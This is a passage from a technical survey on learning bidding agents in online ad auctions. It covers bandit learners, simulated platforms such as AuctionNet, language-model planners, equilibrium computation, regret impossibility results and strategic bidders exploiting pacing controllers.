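- Thompson sampling keeps an estimate of each bid's average result and of how uncertain that estimate is. In each auction it draws a random guess for every bid from the plausible range and chooses the bid with the highest guess.

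The bidders maximize utility in some runs and return on investment in others. Return on investment here means the profit on a slot divided by its price, $(v-p)/p$. Bidders maximize it for each slot separately, whereas a return-on-spend target constrains the total. No budget or target links one auction to the next.

The benchmark is a Bayes-Nash equilibrium, in which each bidder follows a rule for turning its value into a bid, and no bidder could do better on average with a different rule. Under second-price rules, both kinds of bidder simply bid their value. Under first-price rules with three bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a reserve price $r$, the equilibrium bids are

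$$b(v)=\frac{2v}{3}+\frac{r^3}{3v^2}\ \text{ for profit,}\qquad b(v)=\frac{v^2}{2v-r}\ \text{ for return on investment.}$$

With a reserve price of 0.05, a bidder with a value of 1 bids 0.67 if it maximizes profit and 0.51 if it maximizes return on investment. Bidders that maximize return on investment bid less because a lower price both raises their profit and reduces the spending it is divided by.

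These formulas apply to continuous values, so Bichler and colleagues computed the equilibrium of the 21-level version numerically. They then calculated how much an agent could still improve its expected result in the last 50,000 auctions by switching to the best reply. The table gives that figure, averaged over ten runs, for markets in which all three bidders use the same algorithm, followed by the average revenue per auction.

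| Auction and goal | Equilibrium revenue | Epsilon-greedy | Exp3 | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, profit | 0.496 | 13.2%, 0.509 | 2.7%, 0.497 | 0.3%, 0.495 |
| Second-price, profit | 0.497 | 5.3%, 0.496 | 2.0%, 0.496 | 0.7%, 0.497 |
| First-price, return on investment | 0.344 | 11.6%, 0.355 | 2.6%, 0.350 | 6.7%, 0.349 |
| Second-price, return on investment | 0.502 | 3.2%, 0.499 | 3.0%, 0.486 | 1.5%, 0.489 |

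For comparison, Bichler and colleagues calculate that if three utility maximizers colluded by bidding half their equilibrium bids, the possible improvement would be 20% and revenue would fall to 0.25. Exp3 and Thompson sampling end much closer to equilibrium than that. Epsilon-greedy looks worse partly because it never stops bidding at random. Revenue is within about 3% of the equilibrium level in every row.

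The results were worse when the three bidders maximized return on investment in the first-price auction, each using a different algorithm. The market as a whole and two of the bidders were close to equilibrium, but the third, a Thompson sampling agent, could still have improved its result by 18%, a figure that varied a lot between runs. Revenue was 0.363, about 6% above equilibrium, so the bids were too high and there was no sign of collusion.

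This experiment is the strongest support for black-box learning, because all the bidders learn at the same time and the study measures how close they come to equilibrium. But the learning is slow. Even with only three bidders, 21 values and 21 bids, Thompson sampling needed a few hundred thousand auctions to come close to equilibrium, and the other algorithms could take longer. A campaign with a few thousand auctions would end before its agent had tried every bid at every value.

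The other limit is that the auctions have no budgets or targets. The markets in the section on cycles and chaos fail to settle because a rival's higher bid uses up an agent's slack or budget, which forces the agent to bid less elsewhere. That cannot happen in this experiment. Second-price rules make each learner's task even simpler, since bidding its value is best whatever the others do. Bichler and colleagues write that adding budgets and pacing would create a different game in which learning might behave differently.

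### Why some learners settled on low bids

Bichler and colleagues report that Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) simulated first-price auctions between agents that used Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running score for each action, usually including expected future rewards. The agents ended up bidding well below equilibrium, as if colluding, although nobody had programmed them to. This did not happen in second-price auctions, or in first-price auctions when the auctioneer told the bidders the winning bid after each auction.

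The effect of that extra information suggests that the low bids persist because an agent that sees only its own result learns only about the bid it just made. A poor early score for a higher bid can therefore go uncorrected for a long time. An agent that also knows the winning bid can work out what every other bid would have earned and correct all its scores at once.

Low bids of this kind are not an equilibrium, and an agent that experiments enough should discover that it can earn more by bidding higher. When three utility maximizers each bid a third of their value, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids 0.17 and wins a quarter of its auctions, for an average profit of 0.083. If it bid 0.33 instead, it would win almost every time and earn twice as much.

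Whether the agents discover this depends on the details of the algorithm. In a preprint, Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024) reproduced the low bids, but the effect was not robust to changes in the algorithm's settings, even among identical Q-learning agents. It did not appear when Q-learning agents bid against Exp3 or Thompson sampling.

The auctions also differed. Banchio and Skrzypacz gave the bidders fixed values that everyone knew, so the same bidders faced the same situation in every auction. In the main experiment by Bichler and colleagues, values were new in each auction and a bidder couldn't tell which rivals it would have to beat, so the agents had less of a stable pattern to fall into.

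The preprint argued that if learners don't collude in a stable environment, they are unlikely to do so in a changing one. The published version drops that conclusion and states that the results don't imply that collusion is unlikely in real markets. The later reading is better, because results from three algorithms in one small auction cannot rule out low bids from other algorithms that platforms and agencies might use.

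The published paper does show that low revenue alone is not evidence of collusion. In the table above, equilibrium revenue for bidders that maximize return on investment is 31% lower under first-price rules than second-price rules. With two bidders the gap is 42%, and it shrinks as more bidders join. Some ad exchanges reported losing revenue when they switched to first-price auctions, and this may have happened without collusion.

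### Training on a simulated platform

Training a separate learner for every value level is not practical on a large platform, so researchers there train neural policies instead, many of them using the same simulator. Su, Huo and colleagues (2024) built this simulator, *AuctionNet*, with data from the Chinese retail group Alibaba. In each advertising period, 48 agents compete for more than 500,000 ad opportunities over 48 time steps. A generative model produces each opportunity's features, such as the shopper's past purchases, and its value, which varies by advertiser and time. The default auction is a generalized second-price auction with several ad slots.

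At each step, an agent chooses one multiplier and applies it to all its values, so a network only has to learn how to adjust the multiplier. The simulator also assumes that the agents' value predictions are accurate.

In the version with a target cost per conversion, an agent can't exceed its budget but can miss its target, for which it loses part of its score:

$$\text{score}=\text{conversions}\times\min\left\{\left(\frac{\text{target cost per conversion}}{\text{actual cost per conversion}}\right)^{\beta},\,1\right\}.$$

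Su and colleagues usually set the exponent $\beta$ to 3, and the two later studies below use 2. If an agent with a target of 10 dollars per conversion gets 100 conversions at 12 dollars each, its score is 58 with an exponent of 3 and 69 with an exponent of 2. An agent can therefore raise its score by going slightly over its target if it gains enough conversions, whereas the theory in earlier sections treats the target as a limit.

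Most trained bidders learn from logs, because an untrained agent experimenting on a live platform would waste advertisers' money. For each step, a log records what an agent observed, which multiplier it chose and what it won. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to estimate how good each multiplier would be in each situation, and picks the one with the highest estimate. Its main weakness is that the estimates can be badly wrong for multipliers that rarely occur in the log, and the agent tends to choose the ones it overrates. Implicit Q-learning, a common remedy, evaluates only multipliers that occur in the log.

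Generative bidders treat the log as a sequence and learn to continue it. The Decision Transformer is trained to predict the next multiplier from the situations, the earlier multipliers and the return-to-go, which is the value the agent went on to collect in the rest of the period. To use the model, an operator sets a high target for the total. If the target is 400 conversions and the agent has 150 halfway through the period, the model receives a return-to-go of 250 and outputs the kind of multiplier that preceded such results in the log.

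Su and colleagues compared several of these methods in markets of 48 agents that used seven different algorithms. Online linear programming scored best, ahead of implicit Q-learning, the Decision Transformer and a network that copies logged decisions. It solves a knapsack problem at every step, much as the single-multiplier rule does. They had not adapted any of the algorithms to bidding, so the trained networks had room to improve. They also reported the best agent's result for each algorithm with more than one agent in the market, which favours algorithms with many agents.

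Each of the 48 agents in this comparison responds to its own budget and results during a period, but none changes its policy in response to the others. The comparison ranks the algorithms by score and does not measure whether the multipliers settle.

### A language model as planner

*AIGB-R1* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines two networks. Before a period starts, a large language model reads the advertiser's budget, target and past results and writes a short strategy that covers, for example, how much risk to take. Language models are too slow and too imprecise with numbers to set the bids, so a much smaller transformer, guided by the strategy, chooses the multipliers at each step.

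The smaller network first learns from the logs. Then both networks train in a simulator based on AuctionNet, against agents already trained on the same data with other researchers' methods. For each advertiser, the language model proposes three strategies and the smaller network tries each one eight times. The training then divides credit between the two networks. If the eight runs of one strategy average 380 and all 24 runs average 370, the language model gets credit for the 10-point difference. If one of those eight runs scores 395, the smaller network gets credit for the 15 points above that strategy's average.

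AIGB-R1 scored 385 on the standard data, averaged over five training runs. The best earlier method in the comparison scored 376, the plain Decision Transformer 329 and implicit Q-learning 281. With half the usual budget, AIGB-R1's lead over the best earlier method grew to 13% (231 against 204). Practice in the simulator raised the smaller network's score from 343 to 367 without any planner, and the planner and joint training added the other 18 points. AIGB-R1 averaged 404 conversions but scored 385, so it missed its cost target at least some of the time.

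The opponents in the simulator had fixed policies, so the network may have learned to exploit those particular opponents rather than to bid well in general. Dou and colleagues found that the simulator's prices and conversions correlate with the recorded ones at above 0.9 on the standard data, but this does not show how rivals would react if many advertisers used AIGB-R1. The paper does not measure convergence.

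### Predicting the market's response

A network can also learn how the market responds to a multiplier, and a formula can then choose the multiplier. Yang, Zuo and Kim (2026), in *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling*, train a small network on a campaign's history to predict how many ad opportunities remain, and how much the agent would spend and how much value it would get at each multiplier. The formula finds the multiplier at which predicted spending uses up the remaining budget and the one at which the predicted cost per conversion meets the target, and the agent uses the lower of the two.

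Suppose an agent with a target of 10 dollars per conversion has spent 200 dollars on 22 conversions and has 300 dollars left. Its slack is 20 dollars, since 22 conversions at 10 dollars would have cost 220. The network predicts the following results for the rest of the period.

| Multiplier (dollars per expected conversion) | Spending | Conversions | Spending above target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 250 | 28 | −30 |
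| 10 | 300 | 31 | −10 |
| 12 | 350 | 33 | 20 |

The budget allows a multiplier of 10 and the target allows 12, so the agent chooses 10. It recalculates at every step with new predictions, which limits the damage from a single bad forecast.

This method is only partly black-box, because it learns the response curves from data but its designers specify the constraints and the rule that every bid is a multiple of value. This makes the constraints explicit, and Yang, Zuo and Kim prove that the size of the prediction errors limits any violation. The method scored 33.9 on average over seven test periods, 7.8% more than the best earlier method tested, and scored highest in five of them. A version that predicted only the next step scored 31.1, so most of the advantage came from predicting more than one step ahead.

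In this main test, the bids of the other 47 advertisers came from the log and did not respond to the agent. In a second test, the rivals generated their bids during the period and had 10% larger budgets than usual. The response model's score fell by 7%, a feedback controller's by 9% and the Decision Transformer's by 23%. This is better evidence that the method copes with changing prices, but the rivals still did not learn, and neither test measured whether the bids settled.

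The spending curve is the part of the spend map that shows how one agent's spend varies with its own bids when its rivals behave as they did in the training data. If many agents adopted the same model, they would all change their behaviour at once, and the prediction errors that the proof depends on could grow.

### What a score against fixed rivals can show

Each new method's lead is small compared with the differences between test set-ups. DiffBid, an earlier generative bidder, scored lowest of all methods on Dou and colleagues' standard data but was the second-best earlier method in the test by Yang, Zuo and Kim. Neither of the two main comparisons includes online linear programming, which scored best in the original AuctionNet study.

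Even a large and reliable lead over fixed rivals would not be evidence of equilibrium. The ring of three advertisers from the section on cycles, in which each values its favourite slot at 2 and another slot at 1, is a counterexample. If all three have a multiplier of 1.5, each wins its favourite slot for 1.5 and has a slack of 0.5.

1. One agent learns the best reply to these bids. It raises its multiplier to 3, ties for a second slot and buys a quarter of it with its slack. It now gets a value of 2.25 instead of 2, so its score rises by 12.5%.
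2. The platform gives the same improvement to all three agents. Now they all have a multiplier of 3, and each wins only its favourite slot, at a price of 3. Each pays 50% more than its target allows, and its score with an exponent of 2 falls to 0.89.
3. The agents learn the best reply to the new bids. A slot that costs 3 is worth only 2, so each agent has to lower its multiplier to 1.5, which is where they started.

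Every agent replies perfectly to the bids it has learned from, and the market alternates between 1.5 and 3 forever. A test that changes one agent at a time would show a 12.5% improvement. Agents that replan many times within a period would detect the higher prices sooner, but a test against fixed rivals could not show whether they would settle.

A live trial has the same weakness if the platform gives the new agent to only a few advertisers, because it would measure how the agent performs against rivals that still use the old agents. Li and Tang also found that A/B tests in second-price markets have unpredictable biases. The scores of AIGB-R1 and the response model come from simulated or recorded auctions, not live traffic. To find out whether a market of learning agents settles, a platform would need to give the new agent to all the advertisers in a separate part of the market and track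 their multipliers over time.

### Building equilibrium into the objective

In *Large-Scale Auto-bidding with Nash Equilibrium Constraints*, Mou, Xu and colleagues (2026), researchers at Alibaba and Yale, instead train all the agents together. Their method, Nash Equilibrium-Constrained Bidding, looks for the multipliers that deliver the most total value, subject to the condition that each agent's multiplier is the best reply to all the others. The agents have budgets and bid in second-price auctions.

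Their main example shows why the choice of equilibrium matters. Three advertisers with budgets of 7.25, 9.56 and 0.73 compete for ten slots. Multipliers of 0.66, 1.29 and 0.36 form one equilibrium, with a total value of 36.5. Multipliers of 1.02, 0.86 and 0.26 form another, with a total value of 38.4, or 5.2% more. Every advertiser spends its whole budget in both equilibria, so the platform earns the same from each and has no financial reason to prefer the worse one.

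Mou and colleagues have to smooth two abrupt rules to search for an equilibrium with standard optimization tools. One is the rule that the highest bid always wins. In their version, a higher bid only makes winning more likely, and a setting $\tau$ controls by how much. With $\tau=1$, a bid of 10 beats a single bid of 7 about 95% of the time. With a very small $\tau$, the auction works almost exactly like the usual one.

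The other abrupt rule is the equilibrium condition itself, that an agent must either spend its whole budget or have the highest permitted multiplier. Let $a$ be an agent's unspent budget and $b$ the distance between its multiplier and that maximum. Mou and colleagues use the function

$$h=a+b-\sqrt{a^2+b^2},$$

with a tiny constant under the root to keep it smooth. It is zero exactly when neither $a$ nor $b$ is negative and at least one of them is zero. An agent with 3 dollars left and a multiplier 4 below the maximum has $h=2$, so it is bidding too low. If it has overspent by 3 dollars instead, $h=-4$. The method maximizes total value minus a penalty that grows with the square of each agent's $h$, and adjusts a price on each violation until all of them disappear.

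This is the opposite of black-box learning, because computing how one agent's multiplier affects everyone's value and spending requires knowing the auction rules and every advertiser's values and budget. For live use, where future slots are unknown, Mou and colleagues add a neural network that sets bids from the features of each slot as it arrives.

Mou and colleagues prove that if the method converges and solves each intermediate step exactly, the result meets the equilibrium conditions and passes the standard first-order test for a maximum. Here, the test does not separate good equilibria from bad ones. Because there are as many conditions as multipliers, an isolated equilibrium normally passes whatever its total value, and the worse equilibrium in the example would pass too. The method may often find the better one in practice, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

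Mou and colleagues also make an assumption they call self-dominance, which limits the combined effect of the other agents on each agent. It resembles Afiouni and Kroer's own-spend dominance, under which a market has only one equilibrium. If self-dominance also implies a single equilibrium, the method is guaranteed to work only in markets that have just one. Some condition of this kind is necessary because the hardness results for second-price pacing also apply to trained networks.

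The method also works only for a platform that controls all the agents. An agency that bids from outside does not know its rivals' values or budgets, and its own learner would be one more bidder whose behaviour the platform has to predict.

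## Whether unsettled bidding costs individual advertisers

An agent whose multiplier never settles can still spend exactly its budget, but it usually gets less for the money than a steady agent would. Suppose every slot is worth 1 dollar to an advertiser, and the highest rival bid in each auction is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1 dollar. An agent that keeps its multiplier at 0.6 wins 60% of the slots and pays 30 cents for each on average, so it gets 60 cents of value and spends 18 cents per auction. An agent that alternates between 0.4 and about 0.748 also spends 18 cents per auction but gets 57.4 cents of value, or 4.3% less.

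The alternating agent loses because it pays 70 cents for a slot in one auction and turns down a slot at 45 cents in the next. Its advertiser sees a fully spent budget and an average cost of 31.3 cents per slot, but can't tell from the account that 30 cents was possible.

Small swings cost very little. For the steady agent, one more dollar of budget would buy about 1.67 dollars of value, because the most expensive slots it wins cost 60 cents. Counting money at that rate, an auction in which the multiplier is $m$ instead of 0.6 costs the agent

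$$\int_m^{0.6}\Big(1-\frac{d}{0.6}\Big)\,\mathrm{d}d=\frac{(m-0.6)^2}{1.2}.$$

The loss grows with the square of the distance, so an agent that alternates between 0.55 and 0.646 loses only 0.3%.

### Variance forces regret

Yang and colleagues prove a general version of this result, in which the rivals' bids may change in any way from one auction to the next. It is easiest to state with shadow prices. A budget-limited agent with shadow price $\mu_t$ bids $v_t/(1+\mu_t)$, so a high shadow price means a low multiplier. Let $\bar\mu$ be the average of the agent's shadow prices over $T$ auctions, $\mu^*$ the best fixed shadow price in hindsight, $\rho$ the budget per auction and $\bar v$ the highest possible value of a slot. Then

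$$\text{Regret}\ \ge\ \frac{\sigma}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2+\mu^*\,(\rho T-\text{total spending})-\bar v.$$

The first term is the loss from changing bids, and the second is the loss from leaving money unspent. The third is at most the value of one slot, so it hardly matters in a long campaign.

The theorem's main condition is that spending responds smoothly to the shadow price, falling by at least $\sigma$ times any small increase in that price. In the example, spending responds most weakly at the multiplier of 0.4, where $\sigma=0.4^3=0.064$. With the two shadow prices at 1.5 and 0.336, the formula gives a loss of at least 1.1 cents per auction. The true loss is 2.6 cents, so the bound is correct but loose.

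A fixed multiplier already wins more slots when prices fall, so an agent does not need to raise it in response.

Yang and colleagues suggest that platforms could use the fluctuation of multipliers as a simple indicator of regret. The indicator would miss some losses and flag some advertisers that lose nothing. An agent in the example that always used a multiplier of 0.5 would show no fluctuation, but it would leave 5.5 of its 18 cents unspent. If it is a utility maximizer, it would lose 4.5 cents per auction, more than the alternating agent. An advertiser that values every slot at 10 dollars and faces a single rival bid of 4 dollars loses nothing if its multiplier swings between 0.5 and 0.9. It wins every slot for 4 dollars either way, so its spending does not respond to its multiplier and the theorem does not apply.

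### From low regret to an equilibrium

The theorem has a consequence for the whole market. If every agent has low regret and keeps roughly to its budget, then every agent's shadow price must stay close to its average, and an agent with a shadow price well above zero must spend nearly all its money. That is almost the definition of a pacing equilibrium. Yang and colleagues turn the record of such a market into an equilibrium as follows:

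1. Average each agent's shadow prices over time and convert the average into a fixed multiplier.
2. Find the rounds in which some agent strayed far from its average. Low variance guarantees that there are few. In those rounds, reassign each slot to whoever would have bid highest with the fixed multipliers.
3. For each type of slot, average over all rounds to find the share each agent won.

The resulting shares go only to agents whose bids are at or near the top. Every slot sells in full, no agent overspends by much, and any agent with a lot of money left bids nearly its full value. All three steps are fast to compute, so a method that gave every agent low regret would also quickly find an approximate equilibrium, and finding one is PPAD-hard.

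Two gaps remain in this argument. First, the variance theorem needs spending to respond smoothly, but in the markets known to be hard, spending jumps abruptly. The proof fixes this by adding a small share of extra slots, each wanted by two randomly chosen advertisers with random values. These slots make spending smooth but are too few to make the equilibrium easier to find. Second, the argument treats each round as a sample of the whole market, but real slots arrive one at a time and at random. The difference adds an error that grows roughly like $\sqrt T$, too slowly to matter.

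The proof for return-on-spend targets is longer because multipliers have no natural upper limit. For this case, Yang and colleagues also add slots that only one advertiser wants and therefore gets for free. These slots keep the best shadow price bounded, so the proof can discard the few rounds in which agents used extreme multipliers.

### What a platform cannot promise

The result is an impossibility theorem for second-price auctions. Take any bidding method that runs in polynomial time and any $\varepsilon>0$. Unless fast randomized algorithms exist for PPAD-hard problems, there are markets with $n$ advertisers in which at least one of them has an expected regret, or an expected violation of its constraint, greater than

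$$\frac{T}{C\,n^{\varepsilon}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. Because $\varepsilon$ can be tiny, the loss per auction need not shrink noticeably as the market grows. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and a million advertisers, $n^{\varepsilon}$ is only 1.15.

The theorem holds even if the platform chooses every advertiser's multiplier together in each round, even if its method knows the distribution of values, and however the auction breaks ties. A single agent in a stable market can reduce its regret to about $\sqrt T$, but a platform cannot guarantee this for all its advertisers at once in every market.

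### Why ordinary repeated games are different

Nash equilibria of general games are also PPAD-hard to find, yet all the players can have low regret when they play repeatedly. If they all use suitable learning rules, everyone's play changes slowly, so their regret can be even lower than it would be against an unpredictable opponent.

In an ordinary game, a player who keeps changing moves does not necessarily earn less. Against an opponent who plays rock, paper and scissors a third of the time each, for example, every sequence of moves earns the same on average. Players with low regret can therefore keep changing their moves forever. Their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action while the others kept to the pattern. A traffic light produces such a pattern by coordinating drivers' choices. These patterns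 are easy to compute, so all players can have low regret even when a Nash equilibrium is hard to find.

In the auctions used in the impossibility theorem, each extra dollar buys a little less than the one before, so an agent loses value by varying its bidding. Agents can have low regret only if they keep their bidding nearly steady, and a market where every agent does so is close to a pacing equilibrium.

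Budgets and targets also remove the individual protection against any behaviour by rivals, on which the results for ordinary games rest.

### How large the losses are

The theorem establishes that the loss grows in proportion to the number of auctions, but not that the loss is large enough for any advertiser to notice. In the proof for budgets, $C$ has more than 40,000 digits, and for return targets it is at least $10^{23}$. With slots worth a dollar or two at most, the guaranteed loss is therefore far less than a trillionth of a cent per auction. The worst-case loss may be much larger than the proof can show, but evidence that unsettled bidding costs advertisers a noticeable amount of money has to come from examples.

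Yang and colleagues provide some evidence by simulating Paes Leme and colleagues' ring of three advertisers. Each type of slot is worth about 2/3 on average to one advertiser, 1/3 to another and nothing to the third. The simulations cover utility maximizers with budgets and value maximizers with return targets, using the feedback controller and two versions of dual mirror descent. One version adds a multiple of the gap between spending and allowance to the shadow price, and the other multiplies the shadow price by a factor that depends on the gap.

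The multipliers cycled in every case, and the advertisers' regret grew linearly with the campaign length $T$. Shrinking the steps in proportion to $1/\sqrt T$, which gives a lone agent good guarantees in stable markets, did not change this. Smaller steps make the cycles slower but not narrower. A campaign that is 100 times longer, with steps a tenth of the size, goes through ten times as many cycles, each ten times as long, and loses the same share of its value.

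The ring from the section on cycles, with return targets and fixed values of 2 and 1, shows how big that share is. The table compares what one advertiser gets per unit of time in three situations.

| Situation | Value per unit of time |
|---|---|
| All three multipliers cycle | 1.89 |
| All three multipliers stay at 2, the equilibrium | 2.00 |
| One advertiser holds a multiplier of about 2.2 while the others' bids cycle as before | 2.10 |

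In the third situation, the advertiser always wins its favourite slot, at an average price of 1.89. It spends the remaining slack of 0.11 per unit of time on the other slot, whenever the rival's bid for that slot is lowest.

By the standard definition, each advertiser's regret is 2.10 minus 1.89, or 10% of what it could have had. But no advertiser could get 2.10 for long, because its rivals would respond to the higher bids. Settling would realistically raise each advertiser from 1.89 to 2.00, a gain of about 6%, so regret is nearly twice the realistic loss from the cycle in this market. In other markets, regret could understate the loss, because an equilibrium in which no advertiser has regret can still be a poor one for some of them.

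A loss of 6% would matter to most advertisers, but it comes from a market that researchers built to cycle.

### Good totals and poor individual results

These losses are compatible with the guarantee that a market with moving bids delivers at least half of the best possible liquid welfare, because the guarantee covers the sum over all advertisers, while the impossibility theorem is about what each one gets. In the ring, total liquid welfare is 94% of the best possible even though every advertiser's regret grows without limit.

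The loss in the opening example would not lower liquid welfare, because liquid welfare includes the advertiser's budget of 18 cents per auction either way.

The two results therefore do not settle the dispute over whether bids need to converge. The welfare guarantee is a reasonable answer if the goal is an efficient market as a whole. But it does not limit the harm that shifting bids do to individual advertisers, so it is not enough if the goal is that each advertiser can trust its agent.

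Individual results matter to the platform too. Lucier and colleagues point out that advertisers who get poor ones may stop using its agents and place their own bids. They consider this unlikely unless an advertiser can gain a lot by switching, since the platform's agents take no effort to set up and may have better data.

### Cases the theorem leaves open

The impossibility theorem concerns worst-case markets, and in other markets it may be common for every agent to have low regret. For example, when Afiouni and Kroer's own-spend dominance condition holds, simple controllers converge to the unique equilibrium, so each agent's loss per auction should shrink toward zero.

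Lucier and colleagues simulated 16 agents with budgets and return targets over 9,000 auctions, in 12 settings that combined first-price or second-price auctions, two budget levels and three ways of drawing values. They measured one agent's regret against the best fixed multiplier in hindsight. In some settings the multipliers had not settled by the end, but in all 12 the regret appeared to grow more slowly than the number of auctions. An "optimistic" version of their bidding rule, of the kind that works well in ordinary repeated games, performed no differently.

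This fits the variance theorem if the remaining movement was small, because small swings cause only small losses. But all 16 agents in these simulations had the same budget and target, and their values came from the same kind of distribution. With so many similar bidders, no advertiser wins by a wide margin for long, and the ring depends on wide margins. A trend fitted to 9,000 auctions may also miss a small loss that never fades. The result is encouraging for markets with close competition, but it is weak evidence about others.

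A platform could also guarantee advertisers less than the best result in hindsight. Gaitonde et al. and Lucier et al. both compare each agent with perfect pacing, which never saves money for later. The impossibility theorem does not rule out such a guarantee, but nobody has proved one for a market in which all agents learn at the same speed.

The known bound only just fails there. For budgets it grows like $\sqrt{P}\,T^{3/4}$, where $P$ is the total distance that the ideal shadow price travels during the campaign. If all agents take steps of about $1/\sqrt T$, rival bids can shift the ideal shadow price by a similar amount in every auction, so $P$ can reach about $\sqrt T$. The bound is then $T^{1/4}\cdot T^{3/4}=T$, which any agent satisfies. If the rivals take much smaller steps, the bound becomes useful again, but only for the agent taking the larger steps.

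Very long campaigns also fall outside the theorem, which covers only those whose length is at most some fixed power of the number of advertisers. With exponentially many auctions, the agents could in principle search for an equilibrium by brute force, switch to it and keep their regret low from then on. But if 100 advertisers needed $2^{100}$ auctions for the search, a platform that ran a billion auctions a second would take about 40 trillion years.

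### A strategic bidder among learners

An advertiser can also lose because a rival exploits its agent's predictability. Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos (2026), in *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions*, study this with two value maximizers that have budgets and meet in repeated second-price auctions. One is a learner that bids $\lambda$ times its value and updates $\lambda$ with a simple controller, where $\rho$ is its allowance per auction and $p$ its latest payment:

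$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \lambda+\eta\,(\rho-p).$$

The other is a strategic bidder that knows this rule, can predict $\lambda$ and plans its own bids accordingly.

Suppose both draw their values evenly between 0 and 1 and have a budget of 1 per auction. Money has no other use for them, so they may bid more than a slot is worth. In the pacing equilibrium, both use a multiplier of 6 and get a value of 1/3 per auction. The strategic bidder can do better by bidding

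$$\lambda\Big(\frac{v}{\sqrt3}+\frac13\Big)$$

when its value is $v$. It bids high even for slots that are worth nothing to it. This makes the learner pay more for the slots it wins, so the learner's controller lowers $\lambda$ from 6 to about 4.82, and the slots the strategic bidder does want become cheaper. The strategic bidder ends up with a value of 0.359 instead of 0.333, a gain of 8%. The learner gets 0.293, a loss of 12%, although it still spends exactly its budget.

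The bids don't cycle in this example, but it again shows that a bidder can have regret without being worse off than at equilibrium. The strategic bidder has regret because it could have got 0.371 with a single multiplier if the learner's multiplier had stayed at 4.82 regardless. Yet it gets more than it would at the equilibrium, where it would have no regret. Using that single multiplier would have let the learner's bids rise again.

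A strategic bidder sometimes gains by deliberately changing its behaviour during the campaign. Fikioris and colleagues illustrate this with a simple game rather than an auction. A strategic player faces a learner, which responds as well as it can to the strategic player's recent choices. In each round, both players choose option 1 or option 2. If both choose 1, each gets 3 and the strategic player pays 3. If both choose 2, each gets 1 and nobody pays. If their choices differ, they get nothing. The strategic player has an average budget of 1/2 per round.

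If the strategic player uses one fixed strategy, it can do no better than always choosing option 2, which earns 1 per round. If it instead chooses option 1 for the first sixth of the game, which uses up its budget, and option 2 for the rest, it averages $\tfrac16\cdot 3+\tfrac56\cdot 1=\tfrac43$ per round. A player with one budget never needs more than two such phases if the learner adapts quickly. Fikioris and colleagues call the best plan of this kind a Budgeted Stackelberg Equilibrium, after the standard model in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds.

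A strategic bidder might try to gain still more by changing its bids so often that the controller never catches up. In games without budgets, opponents can exploit some learning rules this way, with gains that grow in proportion to the length of the game. The main theorem of Fikioris and colleagues rules out such gains against the controller above. With step sizes of about $T^{-2/3}$, the strategic bidder's total value exceeds that of its best plan by at most a constant times $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring the constant, the bound after a million auctions is the value of 10,000 slots, or 1% of the slots auctioned.

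The theorem requires that the learner's positive values are not vanishingly small compared with the strategic bidder's, a condition that is met if values are in whole cents. Without this condition, the extra gain can be almost proportional to $T$. The result also holds in first-price auctions if the learner can choose only among multipliers.

The theorem limits what the strategic bidder gains beyond its best plan, but that plan can already hurt the learner, as the 12% loss shows. The theorem also covers only two bidders, one of which knows enough to predict the other's multiplier. On a real platform, a strategic advertiser would have to infer many rivals' multipliers from the prices it pays, and it might have little influence on any of them.

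## Whether real ad markets resemble the hard cases

Researchers built the hard cases on purpose, but in simulations that imitate real markets, bids have mostly settled. Afiouni and Kroer offer an explanation for advertisers with budgets: pacing converges when every advertiser faces enough rivals with similar bids. There is less evidence about return-on-spend targets, and none of the studies below tracked the multipliers of live campaigns.

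### Auction formats and pacing methods in use

The theory that applies to a platform depends on what the winner pays and which constraints the agents have to meet. Social Media Today reported that LinkedIn told advertisers "all ads enter a second-price auction system". X's *Bidding and auctions FAQs* gives an example in which an advertiser bidding $1.40 beats one bidding $1.00 for an otherwise identical ad and pays $1.01. Both platforms also take the ad's quality or relevance into account. The evidence for Amazon is second-hand. According to *How does a second-price auction work?*, a help page from the advertising software vendor Teikametrics, Amazon and Walmart both use second-price auctions for ads in their search results.

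Exchanges that sell space on other companies' sites have moved to first-price auctions. Four of them began testing the format in September 2017, two years before Google's exchange completed its switch, according to Rijo's *Explaining algorithmic* (2026). Twitter, now X, switched its mobile-app auctions in 2020, as Aggarwal and colleagues note, so one company may use both formats. Buyers on the exchanges then added software that predicts the lowest winning price and lowers the bid accordingly.

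Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* describes a budget controller much like the one in the theory. By default, Meta enters an ad in every relevant auction and adjusts its bid over the day so that the budget lasts. The page does not give the price a winner pays. If an advertiser turns pacing off, the agent bids its maximum until the budget runs out.

| Market | Payment rule | Closest theoretical result |
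|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn and X, budgets | Second price | Converges if own-spend dominance holds; PPAD-hard in the worst case |
| X, target cost | Second price | No convergence theorem; cycles are possible |
| Google search and shopping | No move to first price in 2019 or 2021 | As above; PPAD-hard if sellers enter several products |
| Ad exchanges | First price | Converges with budgets if each agent uses one multiplier, which bid shading rules out |
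| Meta, budgets | Not on its pacing page | Depends on the payment rule |

Shopping searches make wide margins more likely, because a seller with several products does not compete with itself. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a page has two slots, and the second gets half as many clicks as the first. One seller bids 10 and 8 for two products, and two rivals with one product each bid 7 and 6. The seller wins both slots at 7 per click, the highest rival bid, and pays 7 + 3.50 = 10.50. If the rival that bids 7 drops to 5, the price of both slots falls to 6 per click and the seller pays 9, although neither rival appears on the page in either case.

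### Enough comparable rivals

Afiouni and Kroer use a logit model, in which simple formulas give each advertiser's chance of winning, to find out which markets meet own-spend dominance. A market meets this condition when an advertiser's own multiplier affects its spending more than its rivals' multipliers do.

Slots come in types, such as a search phrase or an audience. On type $j$, advertiser $i$ has a typical value, and each impression multiplies it by a random factor:

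$$\log v_{ij}=a_{ij}+\sigma\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

The random terms $\varepsilon_{ij}$ are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped with a longer right tail. The parameter $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much values vary across impressions. At $\sigma=1/2$, a typical deviation multiplies or divides the value by about 1.9.

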